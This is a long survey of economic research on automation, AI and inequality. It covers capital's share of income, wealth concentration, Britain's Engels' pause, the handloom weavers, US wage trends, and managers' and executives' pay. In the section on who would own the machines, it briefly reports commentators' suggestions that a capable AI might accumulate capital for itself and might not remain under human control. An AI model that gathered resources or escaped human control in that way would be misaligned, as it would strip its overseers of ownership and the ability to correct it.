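Piketty's evidence for a high σ came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when both the ratio of capital to output and capital's share of income were low. Trammell and Patel offer other explanations, such as the unusually heavy regulation of capital at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the stock of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions in both countries once he excluded housing and accounted for depreciation and prices. A house earns rent without anybody working in it, so rising rents are little evidence of whether machines can replace workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also relies on Rognlie to attribute much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and markups.

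### Automation and the return on wealth

In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) add households that save to the task model. Their model explains rising wealth inequality without Piketty's assumption that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is greater than one.

Caselli and Manning's theorem relied on savers supplying any amount of capital at the going interest rate. Moll and colleagues assume instead that fortunes don't last. Every year some households, chosen at random, lose or spend everything they own and start again with only their wages, perhaps because a business failed or an heir squandered the money. Other people must therefore keep building up new wealth, and they will do it only if the return on saving exceeds the rate at which they discount the future. In the simplest version:

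return − discount rate = p × θ × capital's net share

Here p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, θ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time, and the net share is capital's share of income after the cost of replacing worn-out machines. If p is 4 percent, θ is 2 and the net share is 20 percent, the gap is 1.6 percentage points. If automation raises the net share to 30 percent, the gap grows to 2.4 points and stays there after investors have finished building the new machines.

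The higher return makes fortunes grow faster before they vanish, so the biggest ones become larger relative to the rest. Economists measure this with the tail index, which runs from 0 to 1 in such models and rises as top incomes become more concentrated. In the simplest version, it equals capital's net share.

The higher return also takes part of the gain that would otherwise go to workers. Under competition:

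TFP growth = labor's share × wage growth + capital's share × growth in the cost of using capital

In one numerical example, capital's share of income starts at 34.5 percent and automation raises total factor productivity by 2.5 percent. If the yearly cost of using capital rises by a tenth, from 11.5 percent of its value to about 12.6 percent, the increase absorbs 3.45 percentage points. That is more than the entire productivity gain, so average wages have to fall by a little over 1 percent.

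Actual top incomes are much more concentrated than the simplest version of the model allows, so Moll and colleagues added a group of investors who hold risky business assets, partly with borrowed money. They then studied how the automation of routine jobs affected the United States between 1980 and 2014. They assumed that automation caused the entire fall in labor's share of income over this period, that machines cut the cost of each task they took over by 30 percent, and that workers lost tasks in proportion to the share of their pay that came from routine jobs. Saving in this calibration responds strongly to returns, with a one percentage point increase in the return eventually raising the amount of capital by about half.

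Even so, average wages stagnated. Real pay at the 25th percentile fell 10 percent, while pay at the 95th rose 7 percent. The bottom half of households lost 5 to 10 percent of their income, and the top 0.1 percent gained 55 percent. When Moll and colleagues simulated the same automation in a model in which savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, incomes at every level rose by 10 to 18 percent.

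The return gap, adjusted for economic growth, rose from 4 to 5.2 percentage points a year, and the tail index of income rose from 0.54 to 0.65. The higher index means that the top tenth of the top 1 percent get about 45 percent of that group's income, up from about 35 percent. The increase is roughly 70 to 75 percent of the one in US data.

That figure is an upper estimate of automation's role because it attributes the whole fall in labor's share to automation. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that rising markups also contributed, although markups would widen inequality at the top in much the same way. Wages at the top contributed more to income growth in the data than in the model. The model also compares two steady states, and its transition between them is much slower than the actual rise in top incomes in the United States.

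Interest rates on government debt have fallen since 1980, but Moll and colleagues argue that safe rates are the wrong measure of returns to wealth. The wealthiest households hold about $1.30 of business capital for every dollar of net worth, so cheap borrowing increases what they earn. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points and the return gap by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Part of the increase in the gap came from slower economic growth, which automation did not necessarily cause.

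The prediction for wages is less robust than the prediction for wealth. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) models a competitive economy and shows that the labor share at which wages peak depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labor's share is above that level, more automation raises average wages. The paper estimates that the United States is above it, even after labor's share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. But a falling labor share still widens inequality in this analysis, because few people own much capital.

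### If machines could do everything

In an essay published at the end of December 2025, Trammell and Patel accept that σ has been below 1 but expect AI and robotics to push it above 1. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, but a robot that swings its own hammer doesn't need the worker. Once people are no longer a bottleneck, additional machines stay useful, and the share of income going to their owners rises toward 100 percent. They use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and their wages might even be very high. The claim is about shares of income, so it doesn't imply that workers would be poorer than they are now.

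*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reaches the same result through a different mechanism. In its model, production needs both physical equipment, including chips and robots, and cognitive work, and the two never become good substitutes. AI does, however, become a substitute for people in cognitive work. As AI makes cognitive work plentiful, equipment becomes the scarce input, and the share of income going to its owners rises toward 100 percent. The low historical estimates of σ between capital and labor don't rule out this result, because they come from economies in which only people could do most of the cognitive work.

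Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which capital's share instead falls to zero. If people and machines remain strong complements, a huge increase in machines shrinks capital's share, as in the σ = 0.5 row of the table. If they are near-perfect substitutes, the economist Garett Jones suggests, machines could become so abundant that they would be free, like air, and their owners would earn nothing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that labor would then be worth nothing either, since nobody pays for work that a free machine can do. Savers would also stop building machines well before the return reached zero.

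The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) centers his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, on that last point. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share, possibly to 70 or 80 percent, but thinks that reaching 100 percent requires the much stronger condition that investors keep earning enough to add capital, however much there already is.

In the σ = 2 row, suppose that capital initially earns 15 percent a year before wear and tear. This return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 6 percent. If investors require 9 percent (4 for waiting and 5 to replace worn-out machines), they stop adding capital per worker once it has grown ninefold, and capital's share of income settles at 67 percent. If they require only 5 percent, they keep adding capital indefinitely, and its share approaches 100 percent.

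Fast progress in AI raises the return investors need, because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year. If investors also want 3 percent a year as compensation for waiting, each additional machine would have to earn 33 percent a year indefinitely.

That is very high by today's standards. But Trammell and Patel are considering factories that can build copies of themselves, and one that did so within a year would return about 100 percent. They cite the same 30 percent depreciation figure for AI chips, so the disagreement is mostly about how fast machines could copy themselves and whether land or energy would eventually run short. A shortage of land would keep capital's share below 100 percent, but the rest would go to landowners, not workers.

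Even if capital's share of income stopped short of 100 percent, the economy would still be very unequal. In the invented economy of 100 units, the top tenth received half of all income when capital's share was 40 percent, and they would receive 70 percent if it rose to 80 percent. But if Albrecht's objection is right, everybody else would still earn a meaningful wage, which they could save from and governments could subsidize.

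In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disputes the idea of full automation by arguing that there will be demand for some things, including art, podcasts and companionship, precisely because they come from other people. He also points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later, while people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

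Trammell developed this objection further in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run* (2026). Suppose a person's well-being from machine-made goods (K) and human-made services (L) is:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much well-being as human services, so this consumer has little sentimental attachment to human work. If the supply of labor, L, stays at 1 while the stock of machines, K, grows, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from about 12 percent when K is 2 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By then the consumer has so many machine-made goods that more would add almost nothing, and only human time is still scarce. Labor's share can approach 100 percent in an economy where machines make all the machines.

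Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero. Natural beaches and historical artifacts will stay scarce too, and armies or legal teams could keep adding machinery to outdo their rivals. People's time is also limited, so going to a concert means giving up an evening of whatever machines offer by then. Arts, entertainment and recreation currently make up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and pay in the sector is less than 0.6 percent. Even if demand for human performers grew greatly, a few stars might collect most of the money. Trammell's arguments and Thompson's optimism both rest on assumptions about tastes that nobody has had a chance to observe.

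### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would resemble the distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They expect the income figure to end up closer to the one for shares, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or energy. They suggest an eventual income Gini of about 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

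That would happen even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The essay's second premise is that saving rates and returns will differ. If one family's wealth grows 8 percent a year and another's grows 6, the ratio of the first fortune to the second grows 6.5-fold in a century. Wages and entrepreneurship now interrupt this process, because families without money can earn and save, and new fortunes displace old ones. With full automation, a family that spent its inheritance could never earn it back, and machines the heirs already owned would do the work of entrepreneurs. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to put their wealth in trusts that stop descendants from spending it.

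Small savers may also lack access to the best investments. By Trammell and Patel's figures, private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. They attribute the growth to the rising importance of proprietary technology, which firms don't want to disclose and ordinary investors can't easily value. Small savers can still get some exposure through public companies that own stakes in private ones, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could make it easier to value firms or pool small savings. Governments could also make it easier for firms to go public. But even if everybody earned the same return, differences in saving would keep the gap growing.

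Mowshowitz writes that the essay's conclusion follows obviously from its premises, but he disputes several that it leaves unstated. One is that people will still own the capital. He argues that an AI that invests better than any human would accumulate the capital if the law let it own property, and that AI systems would find it difficult to do business if the law didn't. Another is that governments and AIs would honor private property claims of any size indefinitely. Thompson agrees that abundance would probably change people's idea of property, and he finds it odd to imagine an AI that capable remaining under human control.

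These objections challenge the prediction that today's richest families and their heirs would keep everything, but not the calculation of capital's share. They offer little reassurance to people without capital, who would gain nothing if the machines took control from their owners.

Trammell and Patel extend the argument to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and know-how made their underused labor more productive. If labor stops mattering, a country's income per person will depend roughly on how much capital it started with. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries. Albrecht's intermediate economy would weaken this catch-up growth without ending it, since equipment would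 still make workers more productive. A preference for human-made services would help poor countries only if rich customers bought those services from them.

### A global tax on capital

To limit inequality in this world, Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital in every country at once, with special attention to large inheritances. A country that raised its tax alone would lose investment. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the return is 5 percent, and after a year if it is 100 percent. Robot factories would also be easier to move than present-day ones, because they wouldn't depend on local skilled workers.

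The original essay called such a tax "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. In later notes, Trammell accepted that a consumption tax could equalize how much people can spend, leaving a capital tax as the way to equalize wealth itself. Albrecht objects that workers would pay for a capital tax through lower wages as long as their labor still mattered.

Thompson and Mowshowitz also question the goal. Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the machines if they can produce everything and satisfy everyone's material wants. He suspects that the real worry is envy, and argues that anyone who expects envy to survive abundance should expect the desire for human company to survive too. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth even if other people owned galaxies. He is more concerned that the very rich would use their money to gain political power. He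 also notes that people without capital would still need a transfer to live on, though a small tax could pay for it.

All these taxes require a government willing and able to collect them. Trammell and Patel think that if democracy survived, redistribution might get easier under full automation, because taxes would no longer discourage hard work. They suggest that ordinary people could keep some political power because technology may let small groups cause great destruction. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz endorses, expects human violence to lose its usefulness along with human labor, in which case a majority that wanted such taxes could not enforce them.

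## The historical record since the Industrial Revolution

The models do not specify how long wages might take to recover after automation lowers them. Economists have looked for an answer in Britain because it industrialized first and historians have reconstructed its wages and output back to the eighteenth century.

### Britain's slow rise in wages

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, who later wrote *The Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, described English industrialists growing rich while most workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after him and found that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage 123 percent.

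Nobody collected national accounts at the time, so Allen took output from other historians' estimates of GDP. For wages he used an index of manual workers' average earnings, adjusted for the cost of living, and raised it by 14 percent to cover salaried and self-employed people. He multiplied the wage by the number of workers to get total pay, and estimated total land rent in a similar way. He counted the rest of GDP as profit, so any error in the wage or output figures also distorts profit. By his estimates, labor's share of income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent in the mid-nineteenth. The profit rate rose from around 10 percent to more than 20 percent and stayed high until the First World War.

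Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the fall in labor's share, mainly because price changes can keep workers' living standards from rising with output even when their share of income is constant. Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 4 shillings each, and earns 20 shillings, half of the mill's income. A machine doubles output to 20 yards, and competition halves the price to 2 shillings. The mill still takes in 40 shillings and pays the worker 20, so labor's share hasn't changed. But if the worker spends the whole wage on bread, and the price of bread hasn't changed, the worker is no better off, and the gain from doubled output has gone to people who buy cloth.

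Many of those people were foreigners. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840. Crafts argues that historians must adjust wages by the prices of what Britain produced to measure labor's share, and by the prices of what workers bought to measure living standards. He had an index of output prices that did not exist when Allen wrote.

| Percent of British GDP | Labor, Allen (2009) | Labor, Crafts | Capital, Allen (2009) | Capital, Crafts | Land, Crafts |
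|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 21.8 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 18.3 |
| 1840 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 38.5 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 31.3 | 8.5 |

Crafts estimates that profits grew mostly at the expense of landlords, and that labor's share dipped in the late eighteenth century and then recovered. Allen had checked his result using the prices of the time, which avoids most of the problem with price indexes, and still found that labor's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But when he later used tables from the period that listed families and incomes by class, he found that labor's share was 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. Most of the evidence is now against a large, lasting shift of income from labor to capital.

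The lag of living standards behind output is harder to dismiss. Crafts estimates that output per worker was 44 percent higher in 1840 than in 1770, while a worker's earnings bought 27 percent more. Other wage series show more growth. *Unreal wages?* (2019), by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, uses payments to people hired by the year, because day wages don't show how many days people worked. Its series rises 35 percent between 1780 and 1840, close to the 38 percent rise in output per worker. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer this series, and the disagreement remains unsettled.

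There was also little gain to share, since output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1830. The population was growing by more than 1 percent a year, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down. Engels' pause is therefore a poor precedent for a technology that raises output quickly and whose gains go to capital.

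### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show what happened in individual trades. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe what happened to cotton workers. In the early 1700s, people needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn by hand. By about 1795, factory machines had cut that to 300 hours. Cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which families still did by hand at home. Automating spinning therefore raised the demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up the work.

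Then weaving pay collapsed. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence and the factory worker 124. A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy, and the average fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. The economist David Ricardo had assured Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. In 1821 he added a chapter to his textbook withdrawing that opinion, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind.

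The power loom can explain only part of this fall. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, and factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving. The early machines were hardly faster than a good handloom. But handloom weaving was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and the number of handloom weavers had grown by 30 percent since 1806, so crowding probably caused much of the early fall. By the mid-1820s a power loom could do up to seven and a half times as much work, which ended any hope of a recovery. Handloom weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1830, and by 1850 only 43,000 of them remained.

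Handloom weavers could have earned more in a factory after 1815, but most stayed at their looms for years. Some valued their independence. Lancashire also had few other jobs, and the cotton factories were not yet growing fast enough to take in so many people. Employers had more bargaining power too, because the law stopped workers from forming unions, while factory owners could agree not to hire anyone who had quit another mill.

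### Why British wages caught up

Allen attributes both the pause and its end to the supply of capital. New technology let each worker produce more, but it required more equipment, as well as housing and other buildings in the growing towns. He estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at about 0.2, lower than any value in the previous section's table, so firms could not easily replace capital with labor. Better technology therefore made firms compete for capital, which raised the profit rate. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits financed more investment, which rose from 6 percent of GDP in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the mid-nineteenth century the supply of capital had caught up with demand, and wages began to grow with output.

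He fitted this model only to labor's share in 1770 and 1860, and his simulated wages turned upward at about the right date. That is a fair test of the mechanism. But if Crafts's figures are right, the fall in labor's share that the model is meant to explain was much smaller.

Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to new tasks and to workers' power. From the 1830s on, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, and later factories hired people for design, repair and clerical jobs. Workers also gained the means to demand a share of the new wealth. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and unions could not legally bargain for much of the period.

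The timing of British wage growth fits the explanation based on new tasks better than the one based on politics. Real wages were already growing by 0.86 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, by Allen's estimate, while most urban working men got the vote only in 1867 and unions gained secure legal status in 1871. New work may also have arrived earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson believe, since lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. Politics could help explain the years from 1860 to 1900, when wages grew by 1.61 percent a year and output per worker by only 1.03 percent, but cheap American grain also raised real wages in those decades. Some reform did come earlier, as Parliament limited children's factory work in 1833. A low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, new tasks and stronger workers may all have mattered, and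 it is hard to tell how much each contributed from a single case.

### The American narrowing and widening

In the United States, incomes became much more equal during the 1930s and 1940s and stayed that way until the late 1970s. Levy and Temin (2007), in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, credit institutions that the government, employers and unions built between the Depression and 1950. In 1938 a full year's work at the minimum wage paid 27 percent of the average worker's output, more than twice the share in 2005. The top income tax rate rose from 25 percent to 63 percent under Herbert Hoover and to 79 percent under Franklin Roosevelt. During World War II a federal board controlled wages, and pay differences narrowed sharply.

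After World War II, General Motors offered the United Auto Workers union better terms in exchange for labor peace. Their 1948 contract raised pay in line with consumer prices and added 2 percent a year so that workers would share in productivity growth. *Fortune* magazine named the five-year contract that followed in 1950 the "Treaty of Detroit". Other industries copied its terms, and even firms without unions came close to matching them, but Black workers got little of the benefit.

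Between 1950 and 1973, median pay including benefits nearly doubled for men aged 35 to 44 with only a high school diploma and slightly more than doubled for those with only a bachelor's degree, while income in the middle of the top 1 percent rose 35 percent. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, whose tax data Levy and Temin use, pointed out that high earners did not regain their lead when wartime wage controls ended, which technology alone does not easily explain.

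The pattern then reversed. Between 1980 and 2005, output per hour rose 67 percent, while the median full-time worker's pay, including benefits, rose 19 percent. Levy and Temin call the ratio of this pay to output per hour a bargaining power index, and it fell from 0.60 to 0.43. The name is a little misleading, because the ratio would fall just as much if machines had taken over workers' tasks. Levy and Temin adjusted pay with the price index for the whole economy's output, so Crafts's objection to the British figures doesn't apply.

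The median male college graduate's pay also fell behind productivity growth, and younger male graduates had begun to fall behind in the early 1970s. Among the groups that Levy and Temin examined, only women with bachelor's degrees consistently kept up. The two economists therefore doubt that sending more people to college would restore broad gains by itself, although many others blamed a shortage of educated workers for the gap.

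Their explanation begins with the slow growth and high inflation of the 1970s, which turned politicians and employers against the postwar arrangements. In 1978 a filibuster killed a bill to reform labor law, and in 1981 Ronald Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers. High interest rates then pushed the dollar up by 55 percent between 1979 and 1984, which badly hurt exports from the heavily unionized factories of the Midwest. The share of private-sector workers in unions fell from 23 to 16 percent in six years.

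This narrative is persuasive but hard to test. Interest rates, trade, labor policy and computers all changed within about a decade, and the strong dollar caused part of the union decline that Levy and Temin treat as an institutional change.

### Automation's share of the blame

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to declines in the relative wages of workers who specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. They applied the task model to about 500 groups of workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex. They estimated how much automation had displaced workers in each industry, mostly from the fall in its labor share. They then assigned the loss to groups according to how much routine work each did there, and compared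 the result with each group's change in pay.

An industry's labor share can fall for other reasons, such as higher markups or weaker unions. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for both and found that the relationship held. Their controls are limited by the available measures of union strength and market power, but the result is difficult to attribute to another cause, which would have to affect the same groups in the same industries.

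Other researchers have attributed large shares of the growth in wage inequality to other causes. The sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld, for instance, attributed between a fifth and a third of it to the decline of unions, and there are similar estimates for the falling value of the minimum wage and for imports. These shares can add up to more than 100 percent, even if each one is correct.

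Suppose the pay gap between two groups grew by 30 points as automation spread and unions weakened. Automation alone would have widened the gap by 10 points, because strong unions would have made firms retrain people. The decline of unions alone would have widened it by 5. A researcher who estimates what would have happened without automation finds that 25 of the 30 points disappear, and attributes 83 percent of the increase to automation. Another who does the same for the decline of unions sees 20 points disappear and attributes 67 percent to that decline. The two shares add up to 150 percent. If the researchers had instead started from an economy with neither change and added each one separately, they would have attributed 33 percent to automation and 17 percent to the decline of unions, leaving half of the increase unexplained.

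Levy and Temin argue that the collapse of the old institutions amplified the effects of technology and trade. The causes also reinforce each other directly, since robots and imports both shrink unionized factories, and weak unions make it easier for a firm to automate.

The estimates also often measure different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 50 to 70 percent covers changes in pay differences between groups, such as older men without diplomas and young women with degrees. It doesn't cover the widening gap between the best-paid and worst-paid members of the same group, or the income share of the top 1 percent, which rose from 8.2 to 17.4 percent of income reported to the tax authorities between 1980 and 2005. Automation could explain most of the change in pay differences between groups but little of the rise in the top 1 percent's share.

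### Countries with the same machines

Technology alone does not set the division of income, because countries with the same technology have had different trends. Facundo Alvaredo, Anthony Atkinson, Piketty and Saez showed in *The Top 1 Percent in International and Historical Perspective* (2013) that the top 1 percent's share of income fell across the rich world in the first half of the twentieth century. After about 1980 it rose steeply in the United States and Britain, more moderately in Canada and Australia, and only a little in continental Europe and Japan, although all these countries used the same computer technology.

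Part of the American rise may come from changes in tax law, especially in 1986, that encouraged business owners to report profits on personal tax returns. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who allocate income missing from tax returns differently, find a much smaller increase. But only a very large correction would make the American and French trends look alike.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the effect of industrial robots on American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Where industries installed one more robot per thousand workers, the employed share of the population fell by about 0.4 percentage points and wages fell by about 0.8 percent relative to other places. After allowing for trade between places, they estimated that the nationwide declines were about 0.2 percentage points and 0.4 percent. American firms added only about one robot per thousand workers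 over roughly the same period, so robots can explain only a small part of the wage changes since 1980. Most of the automation in the 50 to 70 percent estimate must have come from other equipment and software.

Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner did a similar study of Germany, which has far more robots per worker. An early version, *German Robots* (2017), found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Workers already in the factories were more likely to keep their jobs than similar workers less exposed to robots, often by moving to new tasks in the same plant. The job losses fell on young people, who found fewer factory jobs open to them. Many who kept their jobs accepted lower pay, and productivity rose without a matching rise in average wages, so robots still reduced labor's share of income.

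Strong unions and works councils, through which German employees have a legal say in company decisions, probably helped to protect existing workers. The two studies can't prove this, because Germany also makes many of the robots and exports a lot of what the robots build. Both studies compare places within a country, so they miss gains that reach every place equally, such as cheaper cars. Researchers need a model to estimate those gains.

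Europe is more equal than the United States because its incomes are more equal before redistribution. In *Why Is Europe More Equal than the United States?* (2022), Thomas Blanchet, Lucas Chancel and Amory Gethin used surveys, tax data and national accounts to study 26 European countries from 1980 to 2017. They found that the United States redistributes a larger share of national income to low-income groups than any of those countries, once sales taxes and services such as public health care are included.

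That result depends on some accounting choices. The study counts public pensions and unemployment benefits as pretax income, so part of the European welfare state is treated as predistribution. A lot of American redistribution comes as expensive health care, not cash. Even so, the finding makes it unlikely that higher taxes and benefits are the main reason for Europe's lower inequality. The study doesn't identify which features of European labor markets, schools or companies are responsible.

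### The telephone operators

Average wages and job counts don't show what happens to the people whose work disappears. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross traced what happened to telephone operators. Early in the twentieth century, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network. Because cities switched over in different years, the researchers could compare cities that had just lost the jobs with similar cities that still had them.

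Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have jobs as those before it, because growth in clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs made up for the missing operator positions. The labor market adjusted within a few years, mostly through new workers taking different jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross then used family records to link individual operators from one census to the next. A decade after their city switched, the former operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

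*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) compares this with research on the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s. Employment in the hardest-hit American towns eventually recovered, almost entirely through workers who had moved there or grown up there. Few of the new jobs went to people who had lost the old ones. Other research the paper reviews attributes nearly half of the average earnings loss after a layoff to technological change, because people who lack the skills for new jobs in their old occupation move to lower-paid occupations.

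The speed of the change matters. If a job disappears over 30 years, many of its workers can retire from it and young people can choose something else, but if it disappears in five years, most of its workers have to start again in another occupation.

### What a few episodes can prove

Workers in a booming, innovative industry do not always share its gains, as the weavers' experience shows. Mechanization does not necessarily hold wages down permanently, since wages rose in Britain after 1840. Computers did not make a steep rise in top incomes inevitable, because top incomes rose steeply in the United States but much less in continental Europe.

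Forecasting from these cases is much harder. Britain's industrialization is one observation, and the possible causes of what followed, including capital, new tasks, population and the vote, all changed within the same few decades. The comparison of rich countries adds perhaps twenty more observations, but those countries also differ in their schools, tax laws and industries, so many explanations fit the pattern. The telephone study is much stronger evidence of cause and effect because it includes many cities that automated at different dates. However, it covers only one occupation, held mostly by young women, and the Depression struck halfway through the period studied.

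The conclusion can also depend on which episode is chosen. People who worry about AI tend to cite the weavers, and optimists cite the spinners who found better-paid work at the loom. Both groups worked in the same industry, a generation apart, and nobody watching the spinners in 1790 could have known that the next machine would have the opposite effect. Research on particular wage laws, unions and pay rules can compare many more cases and show how much workers' bargaining power changes the division of gains when the technology stays the same.

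## Studies of bargaining power and pay norms

A firm that becomes more profitable often passes part of the gain to its workers. Economists can measure how much when the extra profit arrives partly by luck, as when the patent office approves one firm's application and turns down a similar firm's. *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), by Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar, made that comparison with US tax records. Workers received about 30 cents of every dollar that a valuable patent added to profits and pay combined. Men and the better-paid half of the staff got most of it, and starting pay for new hires did not change.

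In a perfectly competitive labor market, workers would get no share of a firm's extra profit, because a very profitable firm could hire at the same going wage as any other. In practice they do get a share, so its size can depend on managers, unions and wage laws.

### Managers with business degrees

In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) studied how pay changes after a firm appoints its first chief executive with a business degree. They compared about 1,300 listed US firms and 2,366 Danish firms that made such an appointment with firms whose chief executives never had a business degree, allowing for industry, size and region.

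| Five years after the appointment, relative to the comparison firms | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per worker | −6.2% | −2.6% |
| Earnings of workers who stayed | −8.4% | −2.7% |
| Labor share | −5 points | −3.4 points |
| Return on assets | +1.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Sales, employment, investment | no significant change | no significant change |

US pay mostly grew more slowly than elsewhere but did not fall in dollar terms. The firms sold no more than before, so owners gained what workers lost. In the United States, dividends and share buybacks rose by 1.6 percent of assets.

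A board that already plans to cut labor costs might hire a business graduate as chief executive to do it, so the degree itself might not be the cause of lower pay. The researchers therefore looked at cases where the previous chief executive had reached retirement age. Workers' losses were similar, at 5.2 percent of earnings in the United States and 3 percent in Denmark. Because a board still chooses the successor, the researchers also used the fact that American boards with more business graduates among their outside directors are much more likely to hire a business graduate as chief executive. Pay at those firms had not been falling behind before the old chief executive retired, but it did after a business graduate took over.

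The evidence on rent-sharing, in which firms pass some of their profits on to workers, comes mainly from Danish exporters. If Germany starts importing more of a product from the rest of the world, Danish firms that already sell it there can expect more orders, whoever runs them. Such increases in demand raised profits about equally at firms run by managers with and without business degrees. A 10 percent rise in profit per worker raised hourly wages by 1.1 percent where the manager had no business degree, but wages did not move where the manager had one. Neither group of managers cut wages when foreign demand fell.

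Acemoglu and his co-authors blame ideas that business schools taught, above all that a company exists to make money for its shareholders. Danish managers who earned their business degrees after 1980, when that teaching had spread, lowered their workers' earnings by 3.6 percent, against 1.1 percent for those who graduated earlier. Managers with economics degrees had no such effect. But business school may instead attract people who care less about sharing. The study's 2022 version tried to rule this out by using the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree, and attributed the effect to the schooling itself. The 2025 version leaves the question to a separate paper.

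The American labor share is the weakest number in the table. US census records don't show how much value a firm adds, so the researchers converted the share from wages as a percentage of sales. In a sensitivity test, they could not rule out that this share was already drifting down and that the new managers had no effect on it, though the pay results passed the test. Pay did not recover when a manager without a business degree took over again. The researchers estimate that the spread of managers with business degrees explains about a fifth of the fall in the US labor share since the 1980s. To get this estimate, they multiply the 5-point effect by a 20-point rise in the percentage of employees who work under such managers, and they assume that private firms behave like listed ones.

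### Executive pay

In the 1950s the top US income tax rate was 91 percent, so an executive who talked the board into an extra $1 million kept about $90,000 of it. At the 28 percent rate of 1988, the executive would have kept $720,000. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (2014), argue that high tax rates once discouraged executives from bargaining for more, and that tax cuts made it worthwhile again.

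Top incomes may rise after a tax cut because top earners work harder, stop hiding income or bargain harder for pay. Harder work would make the whole economy larger, while disclosing hidden income would change only the reported figures. Harder bargaining would take money from shareholders or other employees without making the economy grow. In data on 18 rich countries since the 1960s, cuts in top tax rates went with a larger income share for the top 1 percent but not with faster growth. Eighteen countries are too few to settle how tax cuts affect growth, especially as many of those that cut taxes most also deregulated and weakened unions.

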